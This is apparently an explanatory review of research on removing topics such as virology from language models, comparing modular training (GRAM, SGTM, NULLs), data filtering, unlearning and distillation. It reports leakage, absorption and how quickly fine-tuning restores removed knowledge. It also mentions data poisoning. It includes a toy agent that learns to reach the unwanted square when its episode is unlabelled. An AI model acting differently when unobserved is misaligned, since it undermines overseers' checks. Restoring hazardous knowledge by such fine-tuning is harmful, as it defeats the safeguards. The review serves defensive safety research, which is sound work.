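Training the five filtered models took five times as much computation as training the baseline, while the other methods took as much as the baseline. The fine-tuned copies still require a developer to store and run five complete models. GRAM's four modules have 49.2 million weights each and together make the model about a quarter larger, but a version with one module on uses only about 6 percent more weights than the core.

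### Similar scores from different training data

The methods reached these scores with different training data. The filtered model that keeps virology was trained only on core text and virology papers. The core of the GRAM version that keeps virology was also trained on cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and Lisp, because half the batches on each subject updated the core. Roland and colleagues think this extra training improved GRAM on the subjects it kept, since what a model learns in one field can transfer to another.

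Repetition may account for some of the improvement. When training GRAM, the researchers sampled virology, cybersecurity and nuclear text at three times its natural share, and Lisp at four times. GRAM therefore trained on about 120 million tokens of virology, counting repeats, while the filtered model trained on its 40 million once.

A smaller experiment also suggests that transfer is not the whole explanation. In one run at 200 million parameters, without any repetition, GRAM scored 1.11 on kept subjects. A score above 1 means it beat the all-data baseline, which had also trained on all four subjects and had the same opportunity for transfer. The difference could be due to GRAM's extra weights for each subject, the separate optimisers, or chance. Training GRAM with a virology module and no other specialist text would measure the effect of transfer directly.

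Unlike filtering, LoRA trains each adapter on its subject only after the core is finished. Earlier research had found that adding a subject late in training can damage what a model already knows, while mixing it in from the start avoids this. Roland and colleagues therefore expected LoRA to do worse than filtering on core text, but it remained competitive. They conclude that how the data was separated, ordered and mixed made little difference in their setting, where the four subjects together amounted to 1 percent of the core text and they trained for a single pass over the corpus. They warn that the methods' results may diverge with more specialist text or repeated passes.

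### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They chose the learning rates and batch sizes using ordinary models of up to 400 million parameters, then extrapolated them to the larger sizes.

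At each size, the researchers trained only one kind of filtered model, on core text and virology. The series therefore tests one version of GRAM, with the virology module on and the other three off. The blog post describes a widening gap on virology when virology is removed, but according to the paper, the removed subjects were cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

As the models grew, all the methods fell further behind the all-data baseline on the removed subjects, and GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering throughout. Roland and colleagues tentatively attribute the widening gap to specialist knowledge making up a growing share of what the baseline learns. The amount of specialist text also grew, from about 2.4 million tokens per subject at the smallest model size to about 250 million at the largest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger model from that of more specialist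 text.

A wider gap also makes the comparison with filtering more informative, because a close match is less likely to happen by chance. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so there is the least evidence at the sizes where the test is most demanding.

GRAM scored well above the trend at 5 billion parameters on virology, the subject it kept. Roland and colleagues call this result anomalous and mark their guess at the proper value with a dotted line. They attribute it to a scheme they call heterogeneous accumulation, which freezes the weights each small batch should not change. Only the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model in this series used this scheme. The smaller ones used an older scheme, uniform accumulation, which weakened the training of the modules, so the researchers repeated the specialist text to compensate. The new scheme removed this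 weakening, but the researchers still repeated the text.

They checked the explanation at 200 million parameters, with one seed and no repetition. The table gives compute ratios relative to an ordinary model with heterogeneous accumulation, which scores 1 by definition:

| Text | Ordinary model, uniform | GRAM, uniform | GRAM, heterogeneous | LoRA, uniform | LoRA, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
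| Core | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Kept subjects | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Removed subjects | – | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The jump from 0.75 to 1.11 supports the researchers' account of the anomaly, but it also weakens the evidence from the smaller models on kept subjects. Below 5 billion parameters, only the all-data baseline used heterogeneous accumulation, which put GRAM, LoRA and the filtered models at a disadvantage to it. The researchers say they raised the repetition partly to make GRAM approximate filtering on kept subjects, so the agreement between the two there is to some extent a result of tuning.

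The scores on removed subjects hardly depend on the accumulation scheme, so the widening gap is probably real. However, the table also suggests a small mismatch between deletion and filtering. LoRA without its adapters is exactly a core-only model, so it is a fair stand-in for filtering. It scored 0.61 on removed subjects, while GRAM scored 0.69. GRAM's better core can explain some of the difference. Dividing by the core scores, a crude correction, gives 0.65 for LoRA and 0.70 for GRAM with heterogeneous accumulation. The remaining difference could come from specialist knowledge in GRAM's core, which half the specialist batches had updated, or from noise, since there was only one seed.

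### Several modules at once

The main experiment covers five of the sixteen possible combinations of modules, those with one module on or none. Roland and colleagues also tested the combination with all four on. GRAM predicted virology papers as well with all four modules on as with only the virology module on. LoRA did worse on every kind of text when all its adapters were on.

This sixth version is compared with the all-data baseline, since nothing is missing. The other ten versions keep two or three subjects, and the filtered equivalent of each would be a model trained on the core and exactly those subjects. The claim that one GRAM run can replace sixteen filtered runs is therefore an extrapolation from the six combinations tested.

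The researchers were surprised that GRAM's modules combined so well, because they had never run all four together in training, and they cannot clearly explain it. LoRA's adapters also trained on core text, so that training does not obviously explain the difference. LoRA's adapters may each learn the same correction. Suppose text in all four subjects uses technical words somewhat more often than the frozen core predicts. Each adapter must supply the whole correction, so switching on all four applies it four times. Specialist text updates GRAM's core, so the core can learn the shared correction and each module adds only what is particular to its subject. If this is right, the same updates to the core that make GRAM's deletion inexact also help its modules work together.

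### Millions of separate sources

GRAM gives each of a few broad subjects its own module. But a developer may need to remove one article out of millions, for example after a copyright complaint, and could not add a separate module for every article. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) solve this with models called NULLs, in which articles share removable units in different combinations.

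The Wikipedia model has 1 billion parameters. Each feed-forward layer has 500 backbone units that run on every article and a pool of 8,000 "sink" units. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 sinks for that article, so the choice is the same each time the article appears. Two articles share an average of 1.25 sinks in a layer, and each sink serves about 75,000 of the 6 million articles.

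NULLs do not block any gradients, so an article updates both the backbone and its own sinks. The separation arises because other text overwrites the backbone more often than the sinks. If a fact appears in only one article, every other article changes the backbone before that article is repeated, but only about one in eighty changes any particular sink. The sinks therefore learn the fact first. Once they predict it well, the loss on it is small, so the backbone receives little further gradient from it, and updates from other articles gradually erase what the backbone had learned. A fact that appears in many articles stays in the backbone because those articles keep reinforcing it there.

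NULLs fail both conditions for exact deletion, because each article changes the backbone and the sinks always run while the backbone learns. Any match with filtering therefore has to be shown by experiment, and Ghosal and colleagues compared their model with one retrained without the target articles. To remove an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar remaining article.

They tested the models on fill-in-the-blank questions and used a truth ratio that is the inverse of TOFU's, with the correct answer on top, so that a value above 1 counts as knowing the fact. They sorted the facts from the target articles into three groups:

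- Shared facts also appear in other articles.
- Inferred facts appear only in the target article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway.
- Unique facts appear only in the target article, and the retrained model gets them wrong.

Turning off the article's sinks made the model lose the facts unique to the article but keep the shared and inferred ones, broadly as retraining did. Two post-hoc unlearning methods damaged the shared facts roughly as fast as they removed the unique ones.

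This comparison is more detailed than comparing average loss, because it tests whether the two models know the same facts. But facts were classified as inferred or unique based on the retrained model, so some will have ended up in their group by chance. A second model retrained with a different seed would also disagree with the first on some facts, and its scores would show how close a match to expect.

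Ghosal and colleagues also removed a larger body of text, the seven Harry Potter books. They trained a model on 3.8 billion tokens from the books, which formed one cluster, and from web pages sorted by meaning into 5,000 clusters. With the books' sinks turned off, the model matched one trained only on the web pages, in both its loss on the books and its performance on 200 questions about them.

The separation depends on the size of the sink pool, because articles in a smaller pool share more sinks and interfere more with one another. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, a smaller pool left the model slightly further from the retrained one after removal, which suggests that more of each article had leaked into the backbone. A developer also has to define the sources before training. To remove virology as a subject from a NULLs model with one source per article, someone would first have to find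 every article that contains it. Ghosal and colleagues leave requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

### Beyond loss on held-out text

Most of these comparisons measure loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text, not what a user could do with it. A model might become noticeably worse at predicting virology papers and still answer the question an attacker needs answered. SGTM's developers say their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. Roland and colleagues note that loss generally predicts performance on practical tasks well, but they did not test such tasks.

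Ghosal and colleagues ran four standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning. NULLs averaged 0.560 and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 0.555, a difference within the margin of error. This is evidence that the sinks do not harm general ability, but the researchers did not use these tests to compare a model after removal with a retrained one.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Earlier research found filtered models vulnerable to this, and *Beyond Data Filtering* expects models trained with SGTM to be vulnerable too.

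None of the models compared here had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say this tuning could strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. If a developer tunes the model with the virology module on, for instance, the core may learn virology from the example answers. Tuning with every module off avoids this, but the modules would then have to work with a core that has changed since they were trained. Tuning each version separately would reduce the amount of training saved compared with filtering.

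## What happens when the topic is only partly labelled

Using the filtered model as the reference assumes that all the text on the topic has been found, but in practice a classifier has to find it, and classifiers make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98 percent of the hazardous text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Filtering with it removes over 8 percent of the training data. If those rates hold for tokens, filtering a corpus of a trillion tokens would remove about 45 billion harmless tokens and leave about 700 million hazardous ones.

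### The ideal and the real filtered model

When some labels are wrong, there are two possible reference models. The *ideal* filtered model trains on the whole retain set and none of the forget set. The *real* filtered model trains on everything the classifier did not flag, which includes the topic text it missed and excludes the harmless text it flagged by mistake.

| Model | A virology paper without a label | A harmless paper labelled as virology |
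|---|---|---|
| Ideal filtered model | Left out | Trains the whole model |
| Real filtered model | Trains the whole model | Left out |
| Module deleted, strict rules | Trains the core | Trains only the module |
| Module deleted, SGTM or GRAM | Trains core and module together | Trains mainly the module |

The argument for exact deletion still holds when some labels are missing, but the result matches a model filtered with those incomplete labels, not one that never saw the topic. Under the strict rules, an unlabelled virology paper counts as core text, so the core learns from it just as the filtered model would. LoRA on a frozen core has the same problem, because its core has also trained on the missed papers.

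A method has to treat unlabelled text differently from how filtering does if it is to come closer to the ideal model. SGTM and GRAM run this text through the core and the modules together and let it update both. The result then depends on how much of the missed virology is learned in the module, which the developer deletes, and how much in the core.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues proposed that most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the topic still goes to the module, through the absorption effect. Training on labelled virology text first gives the module hidden units that respond to virology. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, those units also respond and contribute to the prediction. The backward pass sends the prediction error to the units that contributed, so training on the paper strengthens them, and they respond more to the next one.

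In the two-unit layer used earlier to compare gradient masks, the unmasked gradients for the core's and the module's output weights are g·h_c and g·h_m. Suppose that on an unlabelled virology passage the core's unit has the value 0.1 and the module's unit has the value 2. The module's output weight then receives a gradient twenty times as large. If the module already predicts the passage well, g is also small, so there is little error left for the core to learn from. (The numbers are invented.)

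Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, similarly argues that a model that can use virology stored in the module does not need to store it again elsewhere. Nardo adds that the module must be large enough to hold the topic, since otherwise the rest has to go into the core. A commenter on the post doubted that the core would stay free of the topic even then, because earlier layers could learn it from gradients that pass back through the module. This path exists in SGTM, where an unlabelled example updates the core weights of every earlier layer, partly through the module's term in the gradient, but how much the core learns this way has to be measured.

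SGTM's developers took a model trained on perfectly labelled English and Spanish stories and ran test stories through it without masking, as if the stories were unlabelled. For each story, they computed the relative gradient norm, |∇θ|/|θ|, separately for the module and the core. This is the length of the gradient divided by the length of the weights, which corrects for the module being much smaller than the core. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the module than in the core, and English stories produced larger ones in the core. The module's gradients were also much larger for Spanish stories than for English ones.

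The core's gradients fit the explanation less well, because they were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish. SGTM's developers point out that this is hard to reconcile with their finding that unlabelled Spanish did the core little harm. They suggest that a gradient's direction matters as well as its size. A Spanish story might push the core's weights in directions that do little to improve its Spanish.

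Dividing by the size of the weights also makes the core's share of the gradient look small. The Spanish module holds about 2 percent of the model's weights. If weights in both parts have similar average size, the core's weight vector is more than five times as long as the module's. Equal relative gradients would then mean that the core's gradient is also more than five times as long. The model had trained with perfect labels, so the measurement cannot show whether a module specialises as well when many labels are missing from the start.

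Cloud and colleagues found signs that a topic can be localised when its labels are narrow, as well as when they are few. They trained a 303-million-parameter model on educational web text and let the token "California" update only one of the numbers that each middle layer passes to the next. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although their updates had not been restricted in this way. But words used in similar contexts have similar representations in ordinary models too, so this is weaker evidence than deleting a module and measuring what the model has lost.

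### Leakage

*Beyond Data Filtering* measures how much unlabelled topic text reaches the core by converting it into an amount of ordinary training. Its developers trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve of Spanish loss against the number of Spanish tokens. They then took an SGTM model with its module deleted, measured its Spanish loss, and read off how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss, interpolating between the two nearest models. Leakage is

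leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run.

In the worked example, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the SGTM model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007.

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. A filter that misses 144 million Spanish tokens produces an ordinary model trained on all the English and those Spanish tokens, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal. A leakage of 0 would mean that the model predicts Spanish only as well as the ideal filtered model.

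A core with a leakage of 0.007 has learned more than 0.7 percent of what could be learned from the missed text, because the first tokens of a new language lower the loss far more than later ones. If every tenfold increase from 10,000 tokens to 144 million lowered the Spanish loss by the same amount, 965,000 tokens would provide nearly half of the reduction. The real curve may look quite different, but a small leakage always leaves the core closer in loss to the real filtered model than the ratio suggests.

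The measurements also use uncalibrated losses, which can overstate how much Spanish the model has lost, so the leakage may be underestimated. It could also be overestimated, because the formula attributes all of the core's Spanish ability to the unlabelled text, when some may come from labelled Spanish, which updates the embeddings in this experiment.

At 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as the unlabelled share of the Spanish text rose to 40 percent. SGTM's developers repeated the measurement at 8, 18 and 34 million parameters and found that larger models consistently leaked less. They kept the module the same width at every size, so it made up a smaller share of the larger models.

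They take the trend as encouraging for larger models, but it covers only an eightfold range of sizes, and the amount of text grew by about the same factor. If the core of every model had learned the equivalent of the same number of Spanish tokens, leakage would still have fallen by about a factor of eight, because the number of unlabelled tokens in the denominator had grown. Reporting the equivalent tokens at each size would show whether the core itself learned less.

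### Modules against filters with the same labels

With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the real filtered model trained on about 7 million Spanish tokens. SGTM came closer than that model to the ideal model's Spanish loss. As more of the Spanish was left unlabelled, the filtered model's Spanish loss fell quickly, while SGTM's hardly changed until more than about a fifth was unlabelled. SGTM's lead over filtering was greatest when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 percent of the Spanish. The older form of gradient routing also declined more slowly than filtering.

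Cloud and colleagues had earlier removed labels at random from their tree stories. They briefly retrained the models on tree stories before scoring them, so that knowledge that was only hidden would not count as removed. With 60 percent of the tree stories labelled, gradient routing had a loss of 1.53 and filtering 1.49, each with an error of 0.02. Routing had the higher loss, meaning better removal, at every share they tried except 100 percent. Its advantage at 60 percent is real but slight, and neither model was much worse at tree stories than the baseline trained on all the data, which had a loss of 1.47.

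The largest effect comes from GRAM. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the training data and trained models of 400 million parameters on the same web text, code and specialist papers as before, with three seeds per method. For filtering and LoRA, unlabelled text counted as core text. With every module or adapter off, the compute ratios were:

| Method, half the labels missing | Core text | Removed subjects |
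|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 ± 0.01 |
| LoRA on a frozen core | 0.99 | 0.85 ± 0.01 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 ± 0.01 |

GRAM lost only 0.03 on core text, so a generally weaker core cannot explain its lower score on the removed subjects. LoRA scored the same as filtering, as expected if its core simply learned from the unlabelled papers.

Ideal removal would leave a model that performs as if it had never trained on the specialist text. In the earlier 200-million-parameter experiment, the labels were complete, so the frozen core behind LoRA never trained on that text, and it scored 0.61 on the removed subjects. The score falls as models grow, so an ideal model of 400 million parameters should score somewhat lower. GRAM, at 0.60, therefore seems to close most of the gap between the real filtered model and the ideal one, although comparing models of different sizes gives only a rough guide.

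Roland and colleagues also trained a filtered model with perfect labels at 400 million parameters, and it scored only 0.92 on core text, below all three methods with half the labels. They suggest that training on the specialist papers improved the other models' performance on core text. That would be a surprisingly large benefit from text 1 percent the size of the core data, especially since the filtered models with 800 million parameters averaged 0.99. Until the reason is clear, comparisons with this model have to allow for its general weakness.

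For this experiment, Roland and colleagues shrank each GRAM module from 10 percent of the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer to 1.25 percent, and the core to 95 percent, because the usual sizes did not work well. They think absorption probably explains GRAM's advantage, but they did not test this directly. Another possibility is that the core came to rely on the modules, which ran on the whole unlabelled half of the data, and that deleting them damaged its predictions, especially on specialist text.

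### A stronger filter

All these comparisons use filters that keep or discard whole documents. Much of the relevant text they miss is in a few sentences of otherwise unrelated documents, and models can learn from very little text. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents.

Filtering individual tokens gives a stronger baseline for judging modules than filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to lack medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used a small classifier to mark medical tokens, then either replaced those tokens with a placeholder or left them out of the loss, so the model read them but did not learn to predict them. At equal medical loss, token filtering left the models better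 at biology than document filtering did. For the largest model, replacing tokens raised medical loss to the level an ordinary model reaches with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering.

Label noise weakened this method sharply. The best classifier already disagreed with its reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. Rathi and Radford flipped its decisions at random with probability r, which gives an error rate of

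error = 1 − 0.89·(1 − r) − 0.11·r.

Flipping one decision in ten thus raises the error from 11 to about 19 percent. Additional errors did the most damage at first and less once the classifier was already poor. This agrees with the Spanish experiment, where a few unfiltered stories noticeably lowered the filtered model's Spanish loss.

A developer can make up for a poor classifier by flagging much more text. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering brought larger models closer to the desired combination of poor medical and good general prediction. Such filtering removes almost all the medical text, and a large enough model can learn general skills from what is left. At any given size, however, more aggressive filtering lowers performance on everything. It misses fewer medical examples but produces more false positives, so the model moves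 closer to the ideal one on the topic and further from it on the retain set.

Improving the labels is another way to handle partial labelling. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on crude labels, in which every token took the label of its whole sentence or document, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. In a separate test, a large token classifier trained on a small one's labels became more accurate than the small one, but document classifiers did not improve this way. A token classifier can evidently correct some labelling errors before the language model is trained, while absorption is supposed to compensate for them during training.

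Researchers disagree about how well filtering will work in much larger models. SGTM's developers cite research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful examples, which found that a roughly constant number of examples is enough to influence a model of any size. They conclude that larger models will need more accurate classifiers. With Rathi and Radford's best classifier, however, filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few examples that get through. The two findings do not contradict each other, because planted examples all teach the same narrow behaviour, while the medical text that a filter misses is spread across a whole field.

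### Errors that are not random

In the tests on tree stories, Spanish and specialist papers, the researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled examples were representative of the unlabelled ones and the module trained on every part of the topic. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text. It might catch papers with "virus" in the title but miss those on protein engineering that don't use the word. The module would then learn little about protein engineering from the labelled papers, and absorption would probably be weaker for the unlabelled ones. Rathi and Radford also note that some text may improve a dangerous ability without appearing to belong to the topic, so a filter that uses a classifier trained to recognise the topic will not remove it.

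There is some evidence on incomplete labels. Cloud and colleagues used only 20 token types as labels in their virology experiment, and the loss still rose on other virology words. The Wikipedia labels had natural errors, but nobody knows which biology passages they missed, so the result cannot be compared with ideal removal.

Cloud and colleagues also tested predictable gaps in labelling with a simulated agent on a small grid with two target squares, Diamond (wanted) and Ghost (unwanted). Only some episodes had a label recording which square the agent reached, and the agent could see in advance whether an episode would be labelled. An agent trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty for reaching Ghost whenever the label was available, learned to go to Ghost when it was closer and the label was missing. With only 4 percent of episodes labelled, an agent with a separate module for Ghost still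 reached Diamond in 70 percent of such cases after the researchers switched that module off. Filtering needed full labels on 20 percent of episodes to do as well. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a toy problem with two goals.

False positives matter for modules as well as for filters. If a harmless paper is labelled as virology, SGTM trains mainly the module on it, and deleting the module removes what the model learned from it. The version for the vetted laboratory keeps the module, so it still benefits from the paper. SGTM also lets a developer leave doubtful papers unlabelled, whereas a filter has to keep or discard each one. In the published tests, however, the unlabelled papers were selected at random, not because a classifier was unsure about them.

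A fair test would take its labels from a real classifier and give each method its own best threshold, because the best threshold for a filter may allow more false positives than the best one for a module. The filter should act on individual tokens, using the same labels as the module. The test should compare the model with the module to two filtered models, one filtered with the classifier's labels and the other with the true labels, and train each with the same amount of computation and several seeds. This requires a corpus whose true labels are known, which also lets researchers measure loss separately on the kinds of text the classifier missed.

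A smaller experiment could directly test whether absorption extends to parts of a topic that have no labels at all. Researchers could label all virology papers except those on coronaviruses, train a modular model, delete the virology module and measure the loss on new coronavirus papers. If absorption extends that far, the loss should be close to that of a model trained without any virology. Otherwise, it should be close to that of a model trained with only the labelled papers removed, which would still have learned from the coronavirus papers.

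## Whether a deleted topic is relearned as slowly as one never taught

Loss on held-out text measures how well a model currently predicts text on a topic, but two models with equally high loss can differ in what their weights contain. One may never have learned virology, while the other may have learned it and then undergone a small change that keeps the knowledge from affecting its output. The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further and may reverse that change with little compute.

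In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the tested model and a filtered model, training each a little further on text about the removed topic, and compare how quickly the loss falls. The filtered model was trained only on the retain set, so its curve shows how fast a model learns the topic when it has never trained on it. If the tested model's loss falls much faster, its weights probably still held something useful for learning the topic.

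Some researchers count the steps or tokens until the model reaches the all-data baseline's loss, while others fix the amount of fine-tuning and report the final loss. A count depends on the starting point as well as on the speed. Suppose one model starts at a loss of 3.2 and another at 3.0, and both reach the baseline's 2.5 after 300 steps. The counts are equal, but the first model regained 0.7 in the time that the second regained 0.5. (These figures are invented.)

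### Copying a filtered model's outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model trained to match a filtered model's outputs also relearns the deleted topic as slowly. In their language experiment, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a filtered model of the same design on the English alone. In the arithmetic experiment, the all-data model learned all four operations from equations and word problems mixed with English web text. For the filtered model, they replaced the multiplication and division examples with more English text.

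They then trained the all-data model to copy the filtered model's predictions (a method called distillation), using the KL divergence between the two as the loss. The training data included both the forget set and the retain set, so the copy learned to respond to Korean like a model never trained on it. They also trained a second copy from random weights on the same predictions. In both cases the divergence fell towards zero, so both copies would pass a test of behavioural equivalence on this kind of text.

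Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both copies and the filtered model on the forget set for 500 steps. They tried several learning rates and judged each model at the rate where it recovered the most, since an attacker would choose that rate. The copy made from the all-data model relearned quickly, while the copy that started from random weights relearned at about the same speed as the filtered model. This order held at every learning rate.

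Both copies had learned to give the same outputs, so the difference most likely comes from their starting weights. The blog post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, by one of the researchers, argues that the first copy kept the structure behind the removed ability, so fine-tuning only had to reconnect it to the output, whereas the second copy had to build it. The experiment measured recovery speed and did not locate any such structure, but the explanation fits the result well.

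A modular model could therefore perform the same as a model trained on filtered data on every held-out text, while its core retains some knowledge of the topic. This is a concern for SGTM and GRAM because their deletion is inexact.

Lee and colleagues then tested a substitute for the filtered model that takes less compute to make. They suppressed the topic in the all-data model with an unlearning method and distilled the result into a randomly initialised model. They tried three unlearning methods, including MaxEnt and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the model's activations on topic text towards a random direction. The distilled models relearned the topic much more slowly than the suppressed models they were distilled from, and in some cases almost as slowly as the filtered model.

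The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic. The model suppressed with RMU got only 62 percent of additions and subtractions right and still got 6.8 percent of multiplications and divisions right, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for MaxEnt. Distillation can discard knowledge that remains in a model but doesn't appear in its outputs, so it helps less when the suppression is poor.

Distilling into random weights means training a whole new model. To reduce the cost, the researchers developed UNDO (unlearn-noise-distill-on-outputs), which only partly overwrites the suppressed model. If θ is its weights and N is random noise, the damaged weights are

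θ′ = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N,

where α sets how much of the old weights to replace and β sets the size of the noise. They then train the damaged model to copy the suppressed one until it regains at least 95 percent of the retained performance, or until it has gone through the training data once. With P for performance on the topic after fine-tuning, they define

robustness = (P of UNDO − P of suppression alone) / (P of filtering − P of suppression alone),

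so 0 means no improvement over suppression and 1 means a match with the filtered model.

Robustness rose gradually with α, which supports the idea that the old weights make recovery fast. The computation needed for repair rose too. For Korean, replacing a fifth of the weights' value helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed for retraining.

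UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88 percent. The researchers suspect they did too little distillation to repair the model, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as its original training.

### Biology on Wikipedia

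*Beyond Data Filtering*, the SGTM paper, tests how quickly its Wikipedia models relearn biology. It fine-tunes all of each model's weights on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, and counts the steps until the model reaches the all-data baseline's loss on biology. Each step includes about 260,000 biology tokens.

| Model | Steps to the baseline's biology loss | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
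| SGTM after deletion | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |

The original corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens. SGTM and the filtered models therefore needed around two thirds as much biology text as the baseline saw in training, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. Deleting the SGTM module evidently removed far more than RMU did.

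The difference between 325 and 350 steps may mean nothing. All four counts are multiples of 25, and if the developers measured the loss every 25 steps, 325 and 350 are consecutive measurements. The counts also have no uncertainty intervals, so they can't establish equivalence within a margin.

The SGTM model had a higher loss on general articles than either filtered model, and a model that is weaker in general might also relearn slowly. To check this, the developers repeated the fine-tuning on checkpoints (saved copies) from partway through the filtered runs. They used the weak filter's model after 8,500 steps and the strict filter's after 8,000, when each was slightly worse on general articles than the finished SGTM model.

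SGTM took about as many steps as the undertrained weak-filter model to reach the baseline's biology loss. SGTM's loss stayed above the strict-filter model's for only the first 100 steps or so. General weakness does not explain SGTM's slow recovery, because an equally weak filtered model recovered no more slowly. But the control also makes the weakly filtered model look like the closer match to SGTM, whereas the original step counts favoured the strictly filtered one.

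In the control, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weak-filter model's at first and then followed the same curve. The developers suggest that deletion had erased some of the biology only superficially. Absorption or damage could explain why SGTM lost more biology than weak filtering. Absorbed biology should take a while to relearn, whereas a little fine-tuning could repair a damaged core, so the quick initial fall fits damage better for at least part of the difference.

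### GRAM and a small fine-tuning budget

Roland and colleagues used a fixed amount of fine-tuning instead. For the children's stories, they trained each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic, then calculated the compute ratio again. The last column, which is not in the original results, gives the share of the initial gap to the baseline that fine-tuning closed.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the gap closed |
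|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 ± 0.012 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.766 | 0.855 ± 0.024 | 38% |
| LoRA on a frozen core | 0.692 | 0.774 ± 0.021 | 27% |
| Fine-tuned copies | 0.722 | 0.806 ± 0.011 | 30% |
| MaxEnt | 0.840 | 0.983 ± 0.051 | 89% |
| DEMix | 0.257 | 0.302 ± 0.040 | 6% |

GRAM gained 0.089 and filtering 0.090, about as close a match as three seeds could be expected to show. The rough calculation used for the earlier scores gives a difference of −0.015 after fine-tuning, with a 90 percent interval from −0.042 to +0.012, which is within the same 0.05 margin. That margin is more lenient here, though, because the filtered model is only 0.13 below the baseline after fine-tuning. MaxEnt fails the same test, with a difference of 0.113 and an interval from 0.061 to 0.165.

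Neither LoRA's frozen core nor the filtered model ever trained on the removed topics, yet the two ended 0.096 apart. The frozen core and DEMix were both worse at stories of every kind. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore evidence of removal only if the model is otherwise as good as the filtered one, as GRAM nearly was.

In the series with 4 to 20 GRAM modules, the score ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 before fine-tuning and from 0.71 to 0.84 after, so recovery remained limited with more modules.

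Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter models on 512 passages from each removed subject, about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3 percent of the text on each subject in the training data. They made up to 200 passes over this text and kept the best loss on held-out text. GRAM and LoRA resisted recovery about as well as filtering, while most of MaxEnt's effect disappeared. MaxEnt had also scored low on removed subjects before fine-tuning, so this weakness had not shown up in the ordinary loss comparison.

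They fine-tuned models of every size, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on the same 0.5 million tokens. This was more than a fifth of the text on each subject in the full training data for the smallest models, and about 0.2 percent for the largest. Fine-tuning restored less in larger models, with filtering as well as with GRAM and LoRA. The researchers had expected this because the amount of fine-tuning text shrank relative to the training data. The trend therefore doesn't show that larger models would resist an attacker whose supply of text grew with the model.

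Comparing the methods at the same model size avoids this problem, and GRAM stayed close to filtering in that comparison. But the series did not include a post-hoc method, so nobody knows how a model whose knowledge was hidden but not removed would have scored at 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues say the budget represents a limited adversary, and they expect that much more text or computation would partly restore knowledge of the subjects even in filtered models.

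### Filtered models under longer fine-tuning

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much longer test of filtering itself in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training. A weaker version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase.

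O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the benchmark that Cloud and colleagues had used for virology text. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the biology questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

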